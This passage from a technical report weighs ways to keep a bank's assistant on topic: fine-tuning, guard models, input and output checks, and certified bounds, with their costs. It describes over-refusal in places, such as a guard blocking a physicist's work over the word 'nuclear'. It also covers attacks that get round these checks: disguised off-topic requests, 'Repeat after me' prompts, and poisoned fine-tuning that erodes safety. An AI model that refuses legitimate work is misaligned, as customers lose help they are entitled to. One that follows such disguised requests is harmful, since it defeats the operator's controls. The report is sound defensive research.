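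Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prevent the damage during training instead. Their method takes a set of safe replies and measures how much the loss on each one rises as training proceeds. An ordinary penalty limits the average rise, which can hide a few severe failures among many unchanged examples. Their rule limits the share of failures:

(number of examples with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α

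where Δᵢ is the rise in loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and α is now the share allowed to fail. They set τ to 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the probability of the safe reply, and α to 5%. When a training step would break the rule, the method changes the step by the smallest amount that avoids this. Each step takes roughly twice as long as usual.

Gradient training can't use a count directly, so the researchers replaced it with a stricter condition. At their settings, this condition limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero so they can't cancel out rises on other examples. In practice, the method again controls an average, but with a very tight limit.

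The experiments used deliberately poisoned data, half of it harmful in the main ones. When Qwen3.5-4B learned to classify film reviews, ordinary training raised its rate of harmful replies from 35% to 55%, while the new method held it at 34% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In mathematics, the new method held harmful replies at 36%, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but the model solved only 27% of the problems instead of 63%. None of the experiments used entirely harmless data like the bank's.

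The protected examples also have to represent good behaviour. Before the poisoned training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 replies labelled safe. This reduced the share of harmful replies from Qwen3.5-4B but raised it from 43% to 55% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. The new method then kept those two models close to their worse starting points.

A third approach is to start from a model whose safety is harder to remove. Some developers now add safety material to pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages or turning them into refusals, but this is expensive and can make the models less capable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transferred the effect from one such model, SafeLM-1.7B, to an ordinary model of the same size. The ordinary model writes replies to safety prompts, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards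 SafeLM's.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Successful attacks rose by an average of 5.00 points for the model that had learned from SafeLM, compared with 11.58 points for one with ordinary safety training. The model that had learned from SafeLM averaged 48.2% on general tests, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM itself. The method also improved Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. A bank could benefit from a base model made this way, but it would still have to train the boundary itself.

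### What happens to the boundary after later changes?

No study found so far trains a domain boundary into a small model, fine-tunes the model again and then measures the boundary. The mathematics experiment by Shang and colleagues is a close substitute. In it, refusals that a small model had learned in post-training weakened after further training on harmless problems. A bank assistant's trained refusal to write poems might fade faster, because everything else the model has learned favours writing them.

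It is therefore risky to teach the finished assistant about a new savings account by training it only on answered questions. A safer method is to mix the boundary examples into every update, or to go back to the original model and train a new LoRA adapter on all the old and new examples. Entesari and Fazlyab's rule might also work with refusals from the boundary data as the protected examples, although they tested it only on safety. The same caution applies to a bank that starts from someone else's fine-tuned model, a practice that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats as a supply-chain risk.

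Compression may also affect a trained boundary, but nobody appears to have measured how. Developers often store weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. Suppose the stored values are 0.02 apart and boundary training changed each weight by 0.004. After rounding, about four weights in five would have the same stored value as before training, and one in five would move by a full 0.02. The average change would still be about 0.004, but with a lot of noise. Keeping the adapter separate and uncompressed should reduce the risk. Either way, the bank should test the compressed model that customers will use.

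There is evidence on safety in other languages but little on boundaries. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages. The effect on safety depended on both the training language and the test language, and compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings. General ability did not predict these changes. A bank that trains its assistant in English and offers it in Spanish therefore needs boundary pairs written in Spanish. ScopeGuard's multilingual results are for a detector, and no comparable results for a trained assistant have turned up.

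The only direct evidence that a trained boundary lasts comes from long conversations. NVIDIA's trained model still declined nearly all distractors late in scripted conversations, but at 43B parameters it is not small. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters stayed effective over long contexts in a 4B model, but they were trained for safety. Chhabra and colleagues tested their repaired models in conversations only for abilities such as memory and consistency. The prompted models in OffTopicEval declined less after answering one disguised request, and it remains unknown whether a small model trained to keep to its domain would do the same.

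## Can a separate check or a mathematical bound enforce the boundary instead?

A trained boundary is fragile partly because the same weights produce both the answers and the refusals, so a change to one can affect the other. The bank could instead use a prompted frontier model, or a small model trained on banking, to write the answers and a separate small guard model to enforce the boundary. Updating the answering model to cover a new savings account would then leave the guard unchanged. ScopeGuard and the Singapore detectors are guards of this kind. A probe does a similar job but needs the answering model's internal activations, whereas a guard needs only text.

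### Where the check sits

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a safety system around the small model Qwen3-4B. They combined existing kinds of check and did not invent a new one. A request goes through these steps:

1. An input check admits or rejects the customer's message. If it rejects the message, nothing else runs.
2. A classifier works out what the customer wants, which selects handling instructions for the model.
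3. A search looks for relevant passages in the developer's documents and supplies them if the match is good enough.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. An output check releases the answer or replaces it with a safe alternative.

A simpler system might have only a check before the model or only a check after it. The table shows what each check would do for the bank if it made no mistakes.

| Customer's message | What the model would reply | Check on the message | Check on the answer |
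|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about autumn." | A poem | Blocks it | Blocks it, after the model has done the work |
| "How do your two funds differ?" | A comparison that ends "the share fund would suit you better" | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| "Which fund should I buy?" | "I can't recommend one, but here is how to compare their fees." | Blocks it | Lets it through |

An input check can't stop the assistant from overstepping in its answer to a permitted question, and it deprives the third customer of a useful reply. An output check handles both cases, but it should receive the customer's message along with the answer, because an answer like "The second one" could be a recommendation or a reply to a question about which fund is older. Disguised requests may also be easier to catch in the output, because a useful answer to an anatomy question has to mention anatomy, even if the question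 seemed to be about banking.

Using both checks reduces breaches but increases false alarms. Suppose each check misses 10% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted ones. If their errors are independent, only 1% of forbidden requests get past both, but together the checks block almost 4% of permitted requests, or about 3,900 of the bank's 98,000. A disguised request that gets past one check will often get past the other, so the real reduction in breaches is probably smaller.

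Zhou and colleagues measured what each check contributed on 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 0.25% | 0.30 seconds |
| Input only | 0.25% | 0.29 seconds |
| Output only | 6.75% | 4.01 seconds |
| Neither | 16.5% | 2.44 seconds |

The output check made no difference while the input check was working, because the requests themselves were visibly harmful. With the bank's question about how two funds differ, any harm would appear in the answer instead. The times in the first two rows are short because the input check rejected most of the test's requests before the model wrote anything, whereas most of the bank's customers would have to wait for every step.

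Judging answers seems to be harder than judging requests. On a broader set of 600 cases that the researchers assembled, the system correctly handled 81% of harmful or manipulative requests, but only 70% of cases that depended on whether the answer was safe.

The checks also increased over-refusal. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the full system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for Qwen3-4B alone. But it blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, up from 1.5%. At those rates, the bank would turn away about 10,300 legitimate requests instead of 1,500.

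All of this concerns safety, not the domain boundary. The system's log shows the question "What is the capital of France?" passing the checks, which is right for a safety system but would be a breach for the bank. The classifier in the second step labelled it a general question, so the bank could send a fixed refusal to every message with that label. The classifier identified 82.7% of requests correctly in a test with 77 kinds of banking question, but the test included nothing else, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise off-topic requests, such as one for a poem.

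Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the checks depend on information from earlier steps. In 200 cases, they ran the output check without the passages that the model had used to write its answer. Correct decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because the check now blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%. An output check at the bank should therefore receive the same product pages as the assistant. In a second experiment, the system recorded the input check's rejections but didn't act on them, and the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. This drop is unsurprising, since an unenforced rejection offers little protection, though the researchers present it as evidence that coordination matters.

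The system records each decision, with the rule and the evidence behind it. This would help the bank more than the overall scores, since staff could see which check had turned a customer away and correct it.

### A guard that takes its rule as a question

Many guard models learn a fixed list of harmful categories, and no such list contains one bank's rule about funds. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-billion-parameter guard model from the French company Mistral that takes the rule as a plain-language question instead. The model learned to apply many different rules during training, so a developer can change the rule by editing a prompt, without retraining the model.

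Each input has a fixed system message and three parts: an instruction that says how strict to be, a question, and the text to judge. The bank's question might be "Does this reply recommend a particular investment?", and the text would be the customer's message with the assistant's reply. The model produces a number for each of two possible next tokens, z_yes and z_no, and the software turns them into a score:

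s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a yes. If z_yes exceeds z_no by 1, for example, the score is about 0.73. A bank that found the guard too strict could reword the question or raise the threshold to 0.8.

The guard is itself a small model that follows a prompt. Lei and colleagues failed to produce such a model when they trained two models to obey any boundary. Calvi and colleagues had an easier task because their model only has to answer yes or no, and they used about 54.1 million training examples, compared with 2,000 for Lei and colleagues.

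About 4.4 million of those examples came from a language model that rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. The training data pairs each rewritten text with two questions, one about each rule. For example, a text that encourages someone to burn down a house while people sleep is labelled yes for "physical violence" and no for the neighbouring category. A model that only recognised harmful text would get one of the two wrong. Boundary pairs instead combine one rule with two similar texts, and the researchers used that arrangement for their test of unfamiliar rules.

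On standard tests of text safety, Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times larger. On unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the OpenAI model 94.1%. The OpenAI model writes out its reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral produces a single token. A third guard, the four-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5-Safety, also reasoned in this test and scored 91.8%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, a news report on the paper.

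The unfamiliar rules still concerned harm, such as fraud, weapons and violations of privacy. Ten of their 12 broad groups have a rough counterpart in the training data, although none of the detailed categories match exactly. These scores therefore don't show that Shieldstral can enforce a domain boundary, and nobody has published a test of it with a question such as "Is this message about something other than banking?"

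The scores are also less impressive than they look, because "yes" may have been the right answer for more than half the texts. On a similar set used during development, the untrained base model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time. A guard that always answered "yes" would therefore have had an F1 of about 77% on that set. Training on public data alone gave 61.1%, and adding the rewritten texts raised this to 84.4%. The final version, which blends the weights of three models, reached 88.7%. Its precision and recall imply that it still answered "yes" to roughly one in eight texts that broke only a neighbouring rule. If the bank's guard made the same kind of error, it would block many permitted questions about funds.

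The Decoder reports one such error, in which a medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because the word "nuclear", which comes up often in his work, set off the model's safety filters. A company that writes its own questions for a guard can at least correct an error like this without waiting for the model's maker.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

A guard may do well on every known attack and still fail against a new one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore looked for a mathematical limit that holds whatever the customer writes. Their method, VALID, uses a large general model L and a small guide model G, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain. For a customer's message x, the system works as follows:

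1. L writes an answer y with N_y tokens.
2. The system accepts the answer if log [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN_y.
3. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, the system replies "Abstained".

Here L(y | x) is the probability that L assigns to the whole answer given the message, and G(y) is the probability that the guide assigns to the same answer without the message. The logarithm has base 2, and k sets how strict the check is. The right-hand side includes the length N_y because the gap between the two models tends to grow with every token, so a fixed limit would reject long answers merely for being long.

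If M is the complete system, then for every possible message x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN_y) · T · G(y)

The bound holds because the system accepts an answer y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN_y) · G(y), so the probability that a single attempt produces and accepts y can't exceed that value. Over T attempts, the probability is at most T times that value. The customer's message can change L, but G does not take it as input, so no wording can raise the bound.

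Emde and colleagues illustrate the rule with a permitted and a forbidden answer. L gives every token in both answers a probability of 0.1, but the guide gives each token 0.05 in the permitted answer and 0.01 in the forbidden one. Suppose both answers have ten tokens, k is 2 and T is 1.

| | Permitted answer | Forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| L(y \| x) / G(y), per token | 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 | 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 |
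| Base-2 logarithm, per token | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Decision, with k = 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Bound for any message | 2²⁰ × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ | 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |

An attacker might write "Repeat after me" followed by the forbidden answer, which could raise L's probability of giving that answer to 0.9 per token. The ratio then becomes 90 and its logarithm about 6.5, so the system rejects the answer by a wider margin. The system accepts the answer only when L's average probability is 0.04 per token or less, and L would then almost never write it. Emde and colleagues point out that the attacker has to make the answer less likely in order to get it through.

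The rule can also reject good answers for the same reason. If L gave each token of the permitted answer a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be 18 and its logarithm 4.2, which is over the limit. A larger k would accept the answer but weaken the bound.

Emde and colleagues tested this trade-off on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as L and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They took the off-topic answers from a general-knowledge collection. When they set k to reject 10% of proper medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. On a test of medical research questions, the system's score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when they required a bound of at most 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the collection, and to 47.7% when they required at most 10⁻¹⁰.

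### What the certificate leaves out

Emde and colleagues call the bound on one answer an atomic certificate. A domain certificate is the largest of these bounds over a set of forbidden answers. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues compute the domain certificate for a test collection. The formula also applies to an answer outside the collection, but the bound on that answer could be much larger.

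The certificate doesn't limit the total probability of forbidden answers either. Emde and colleagues suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for an example system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain answer a year. Over about 315 million requests a year, any particular forbidden answer would appear at most 0.3 times on average. But if the forbidden set contained 1,000 answers, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, the guarantee would allow up to 315 breaches a year, and there are far more than 1,000 ways to recommend a fund. The researchers use the worst single answer because they say the bound on the total is impractical to compute.

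The certificate also doesn't show whether an answer is true. The guide measures how much an answer resembles text from the domain, and Emde and colleagues expect it to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also doesn't account for context. "Once a year" is a sensible reply from a tax assistant to someone who asks how often to file a return, but the guide would also accept it as a reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

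This is a serious weakness for the bank's rule on funds. "Our share fund has the lower fee" and "Our share fund is the better choice" both use banking vocabulary, so a guide trained on banking text would probably accept both. VALID could keep the assistant from writing poems, but the bank would need something else to stop it from recommending investments. To use VALID, the bank would also need the probability that L assigned to its answer, which not every API provides.

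### Training the guide on both sides of the boundary

A guide trained from scratch on one domain models language poorly. PRISM, the method Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) present in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, instead starts from a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 (1B). Such a model can't serve as a guide without further training, because it assigns high probability to any fluent text. In their test, it rejected only 8.7% of off-topic answers. They therefore trained it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects, to make it score the medical answers high and the others low.

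They compared four training objectives. The simplest, gradient ascent, minimises

L_GA = −E_medical[log G(y)] + E_other[log G(y)]

where E is an average over the answers in each group. The first term rewards the guide for making medical answers probable, and the second rewards it for making the others improbable. Two further objectives, DPO and a related method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), also limit how far the guide moves from its starting point. The fourth turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score.

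All values in the table are percentages. The first two columns come from a test in which Llama-3-8B wrote the answers. The last two show the score on medical research questions when all the off-topic answers must stay within the stated bound. Without any check, the score was 72.5%.

| Guide | Off-topic answers rejected | Medical answers rejected | Score at 10⁻⁵ | Score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
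| VALID | 90.5 | 9.4 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM, NPO | 92.3 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 14.3 |
| PRISM, DPO | 95.0 | 5.8 | 28.5 | 13.2 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 97.6 | 3.1 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM, classifier | 98.5 | 8.6 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

VALID does much worse here than the 66.7% and 47.7% its developers reported, possibly because a domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the collection. If Zhang and colleagues used a more varied set of off-topic answers, a few difficult ones could have forced a much stricter k.

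The classifier lost almost nothing even at the tighter bound, but its certified score mainly reflects how well it separated the answers in the test collection. The proof never uses the fact that G is a probability, so it holds for any positive score that ignores the customer's message. By the same logic, an ordinary filter that always blocks a certain sentence has a bound of zero on that sentence. The bound therefore adds little protection against forbidden answers that the classifier misjudges.

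Zhang and colleagues also tried 100 mathematics questions disguised as medical stories, such as calculating a dose. VALID rejected 86% of the answers to these, but also 17% of genuine medical answers. The classifier rejected all the disguised answers and no genuine ones. In another test, Llama-3-8B wrote convincing explanations for wrong answers to medical questions. These were difficult for all the guides, but the classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.64 for VALID.

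The classifier may be relying partly on writing style. Its medical training answers came from research papers, while language models wrote about two-thirds of its off-topic ones. In the main test, it wrongly rejected 0.1% of medical answers taken from the papers but 8.6% of those that Llama wrote. The second figure is more relevant to a bank's assistant, which writes every answer itself. At that rate, the classifier would reject about 8,400 of the bank's 98,000 legitimate answers. The researchers also appear to have chosen a separate threshold for several of the tests, whereas a deployed system has to use a single one.

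PRISM, unlike VALID, uses forbidden examples, so the bank could train the guide with recommendations as forbidden answers and factual comparisons of the same funds as permitted ones. The bank's own assistant would write both, so that the guide couldn't tell them apart by style. No published work has tested this. The guide would also still judge each answer without seeing the question, so "The share fund" would get the same score whether the customer had asked which fund charges less or which one to buy.

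## What do the two approaches cost to build, run and keep up to date?

A trained assistant, guard or guide model needs examples, a machine to run on and staff who can retrain it. A prompted frontier model takes less work at the start, but the bank pays for every request and depends on a provider that can change the model or its price.

| Cost | Prompted frontier model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
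| Before launch | Writing a prompt and trying out versions | Writing and checking examples, then several training runs |
| Testing | Test requests, and people to read doubtful replies | The same, for every trained version that might be used |
| Each request | Tokens at the provider's price | Almost nothing until the processor is full |
| Each month | Monitoring | Monitoring, hosting and technical staff |
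| Outside changes | New prices, new versions, retired models | New base models, if the bank wants them |

The bank has to write its policy and build a test set either way, so those costs don't affect the comparison.

### The price of one request

Suppose each request consists of a 1,500-token system prompt, a 300-token question and a 200-token answer. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of text that stays the same between requests, such as the system prompt, and charges less to reuse it. OpenAI calculates the charge as

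charge = (input × r_in + cached input × r_cached + output × r_out) / 1,000,000

where each r is a price per million tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, gave $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output with GPT-6.2 Astra. One request therefore costs

without caching: (1,800 × 8 + 200 × 40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0224

with caching: (300 × 8 + 1,500 × 0.40 + 200 × 40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0110

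The table adds GPT-6.2 Sol and two cheaper OpenAI models. The first three price columns are per million tokens, and the last two show the cost of 100,000 requests.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | No caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2,240 | $1,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $560 | $275 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $280 | $137.50 |
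| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $28 | $14.50 |

These figures exclude the charge for caching the prompt. For Astra, this is $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes of storage or $20 for 12 hours. Storing the prompt again every half hour would cost about $22 a month. An assistant that gets one question an hour would lose money on the 30-minute rate, because the stored prompt would expire before the next question. The 12-hour rate pays for itself from the third request.

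A trained small model saves money mainly because the bank no longer pays a frontier model's price for the answer. Training also puts the rules into the weights, so the bank doesn't pay to send them with every question, but caching removes most of that advantage. With caching, the system prompt accounts for only about 5% of the cost of an Astra request, while the answer accounts for 73%. The bank could add 1,000 tokens of worked examples to the prompt for another $40 per 100,000 requests.

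Real requests may cost more than this example. If Astra wrote 400 tokens of reasoning before each answer, billed as output, the cached price would rise from $0.011 to $0.027. Adding 2,000 tokens of product pages to each question would bring it to $0.043, since the pages would differ between questions and mostly miss the cache. OpenAI also charges 10% more for its newer models if the customer requires data to stay in a particular region, as a bank might.

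### What training costs

The computing needed to train a small model is cheap. López-Ávila and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter model on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, for up to 12 passes through the data, with eight examples in each step. Twelve passes over about 40,000 refusals would take about 60,000 steps. If each step took two seconds and the processor cost $4 an hour (both assumed), one run would take about 33 hours and cost about $130. Ten runs would cost less than a few days of an engineer's time.

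Testing the results takes more work. The researchers saved a copy of the adapter after every pass, so one run produced 12 candidates. Testing all 12 on the researchers' 10,868 requests (political prompts, boundary pairs and safe XSTest questions) would produce about 130,000 replies. A program can judge most of these, but if people had to read 5% of them at 30 seconds each (again assumed), that would take 54 hours. Writing and checking the training examples would probably take longer.

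Developing a prompt also requires repeated tests. Trying 20 versions on 3,000 requests each would cost about $660 with Astra and caching. But the bank can change the prompt and start another test within minutes, and doesn't need anyone who knows how to train a model.

### When does the small model pay for itself?

The break-even point is the number of requests at which the two approaches cost the same:

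n = F / (p − t)

where F is the fixed monthly cost of the trained model, p is the price of a request to the frontier model, and t is the cost of one more request to the trained model. F covers only what the bank would spend beyond the cost of prompting. The amounts below are all assumptions, and a bank should replace them with its own.

| Fixed cost | Per month | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | $2,500 | 300 extra hours at $100, spread over a year |
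| Hosting | $1,500 | One processor at about $2 an hour, running all the time |
| Upkeep | $1,000 | 10 extra hours at $100 |
| Total (F) | $5,000 | |

The bank pays for the processor whether or not customers use it, so t is close to zero. Dividing $5,000 by the price of a request gives the number of requests a month at which the trained model breaks even.

| Compared with | No caching | With caching |
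|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 223,000 | 455,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 893,000 | 1.8 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.9 million | 34.5 million |

Caching roughly doubles the break-even point. The choice of model matters far more, because the same request costs about 76 times as much with Astra as with Luna. The break-even figures for Luna are probably too low, because 34.5 million requests a month averages 13 per second, and one processor might not keep up at busy times.

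At low volumes, the trained model is much more expensive. The costs in the next table include caching.

| Requests per month | Astra | Sol | Trained model | Trained model, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $110 | $27.50 | $5,000 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | $1,100 | $275 | $5,000 | $0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | $11,000 | $2,750 | $5,000 | $0.005 |

At 100,000 requests a month, the volume used for the bank throughout, hosting alone would cost more than Astra. Other assumptions could reverse this. A bank with spare room on a processor it already owns, and half the extra staff time, would have fixed costs of $1,750 and break even against Astra at 159,000 requests. With the original fixed costs of $5,000 but with the reasoning and product pages described above, it would break even at 116,000.

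The calculation also assumes that both models keep to the domain equally well, and small differences could cost more than the tokens. Suppose each wrong refusal leads to a telephone call that costs the bank $5. With 98,000 legitimate requests a month, one percentage point of wrong refusals means 980 calls, or $4,900, which is nearly the whole fixed cost of the trained model. The bank should measure how well each model behaves before comparing prices, and rule out a cheap model that wrongly refuses too many requests.

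### Prices that move

The provider can change p after the bank has paid for training. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The old prices were $1 and $6, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Without caching, the cut would have lowered the cost of the bank's request from $0.003 to $0.0006 and raised the break-even point from 1.7 million requests a month to 8.3 million. GPT-6 Luna has since roughly doubled that break-even point.

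Some price cuts are temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August price of $4 and $20 as promotional, guaranteed only until 21 November. A bank that always wants the best model also can't count on its bill falling, because the strongest models haven't become cheaper in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of its generation, cost $5 and $30 before the promotion, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40.

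### Hosting and speed

A bank that runs its own model also has to maintain the hardware. TechTarget's *IT orgs face tricky cost calculus for self-hosted AI inference* reports that BNP Paribas, a French bank, moved to models on its own hardware in three data centres. One of the bank's technical architects said the total cost was lower than with cloud services, but he found it difficult to calculate consistently because it includes servers, buildings and network staff. BNP Paribas processes about 1.5 billion tokens a day, some 225 times as many as the assistant here would at 100,000 requests a month, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a small deployment would save money.

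Hardware also limits how fast a model can answer. To write each token, the processor has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, so a processor that reads 600 GB per second needs at least 27 milliseconds per token, or 5.3 seconds for a 200-token answer. If 20 customers ask at once, the processor can read the weights once for all of them, which is why a busy processor costs so much less per request than a mostly idle one. Storing the weights in a quarter of the space would cut the minimum time for that answer to 1.3 seconds, but the bank would have to check that the compression hadn't shifted the boundary between questions the model answers and questions it declines.

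Customers don't necessarily get faster responses from a small model, because a frontier model's provider can run it across many fast processors. We have not yet found a published comparison of response times between a trained small model and a prompted frontier model kept to the same domain.

More figures exist for separate checks. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives ranges of 15 to 50 milliseconds for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. These are a software vendor's rules of thumb, not measurements. A check that writes only a short verdict may not need expensive hardware. In *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (2025), the more powerful A100 processor was hardly faster than the cheaper A10G when handling one request at a time.

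How much of the delay customers notice depends partly on whether the check is applied to the input or the output. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that an input check can run alongside the main model, whereas an output check may have to hold back the answer until the check is complete. The study, a partnership with NVIDIA, timed most models one request at a time on very fast processors, so a bank will probably see longer delays on modest hardware at busy times.

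Red Hat published a benchmark of such checks in October 2026. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) compares Red Hat's guardrails with Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe, on safety, latency and cost. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells both the guardrails and software for running models on a company's own machines. TechTarget's *Red Hat AI updates target mounting cost, sovereignty worries* reports a Red Hat vice president telling customers that cloud AI services become too expensive at scale. A bank should repeat any such comparison on its own requests before relying on it.

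A decision model reads a text and a question in one pass and returns a probability for each possible answer. It usually generates no tokens, so a decision costs about as much as reading the input. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, by the email-security company Abnormal, compared 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. The frontier models had the best overall scores, but each improvement in score cost far more than the one before.

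Abnormal also measured how many attacks each model caught when 99% of its alarms had to be correct. All 34 open models that the company ran itself caught only a small fraction, whereas OpenAI's rented decision service caught most of the attacks that one frontier model did, at much lower cost. Detecting malicious email differs from keeping a model to banking, but the result suggests that a free model on the bank's own processor could be a false economy if the bank must avoid turning away legitimate customers. A rented decision service would also let the bank add a check without hosting anything.

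### Four kinds of maintenance

Suppose the bank's lawyers decide that the assistant may now recommend savings accounts, but still not funds. With a prompted model, someone edits a sentence, reruns the tests and can release the change the same day. With a trained model, staff have to find every example in which the assistant declines to recommend a savings account, write new answers, retrain and test. Any old examples left in the data would train the model to keep declining. The bank could put the new rule in the trained model's system prompt in the meantime, but the earlier training would make the model less likely to follow it.

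Both approaches require work when the base model is replaced. A prompt can be moved to a new model in seconds, but its effect may change. In OffTopicEval, reminders helped one model and caused over-refusal in another. A LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so the bank has to train a new one. It can reuse the requests and the answers its staff wrote. If it used the model's own replies, as López-Ávila and colleagues did, it would have to generate and check new ones.

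The main difference is who decides when to replace the model. A bank can keep an open model for as long as its hardware and software support it, but a provider can retire a hosted model, even one the bank has fine-tuned. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and existing customers can use their fine-tuned models only until the company retires the base models.

To add Spanish to an English assistant that uses a frontier model which already knows the language, the bank might only need to add a Spanish refusal sentence to the prompt. It would still need Spanish test requests, written or checked by someone who knows how customers phrase them. A trained model needs the same tests plus Spanish training examples, and then another round of tests in English.

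The last case is a failure in use, such as a customer discovering that the assistant will recommend a fund if asked to "rank them for someone like me". The bank can add a rule or an example to a prompt within an hour, but a growing list of exceptions can cause problems elsewhere, as some additions to the OffTopicEval prompts did. For a trained model, staff would write perhaps 50 variants of the request, along with permitted requests to rank funds by fee, and retrain. That could take days, so the bank would need a temporary filter or guard. With either approach, the bank should add the failure to its permanent test set so that staff notice if a later change brings it back.

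### Hosted models also change

A bank that never changes its prompt still has to keep testing it, because a hosted model's behaviour can change between versions. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for mental-health advice. They wrote 19 cases from the viewpoints of a clinician, a family member and a patient, and collected 855 replies from each model. They used another model to check whether each reply included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a doctor. The figures for three generations of Google's Flash models are the percentages of replies that included a disclaimer.

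| Model | To clinicians | To family members | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 24 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the three groups, the disclaimer rate fell from about 19% to 2% and then to less than 1%. A developer who relied on the older model to add the disclaimer would have lost it by upgrading. The newer models were still cautious in some ways, since Gemini 3.7 Flash advised 93% of patients to consult a professional.

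Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across companies or generations, so a developer couldn't have predicted the change. Their audit used no system prompt, so it measured default behaviour, which matters most for anything the prompt doesn't cover. The bank could instruct its model to include a disclaimer, and a newer model might follow that instruction better than an older one.

A hosted model can change even when the bank hasn't upgraded it. Only five of the 41 models had a dated version that the researchers could specify in their requests. They reached the others through names such as a general product label, and in some cases the company can put a different model behind the name without notice. A bank should use a dated version where one exists, record the version used for each request, and run its boundary tests on a schedule as well as after known changes. A model on the bank's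 own machine changes only when the bank changes the weights or the software that runs them.

### One model for many policies

Maintenance becomes harder when one company needs several boundaries. A bank might operate in countries with different rules on advice, or let its staff ask questions that customers can't. With n rules that can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Eight rules give 256, so training a separate adapter for each combination soon becomes impractical. A prompted model needs only the relevant rules in its prompt.

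Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, try to give trained models the same flexibility. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that produces a LoRA adapter for whichever policies the developer selects. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed model turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers.
2. The developer supplies a mask m, which has a 1 for each policy to apply and a 0 for each policy to ignore.
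3. The hypernetwork combines the selected policies and produces the two narrow tables of a LoRA adapter, A(m) and B(m).
4. The software adds the adapter to the unchanged language model, so a table of weights W becomes W + B(m)A(m).

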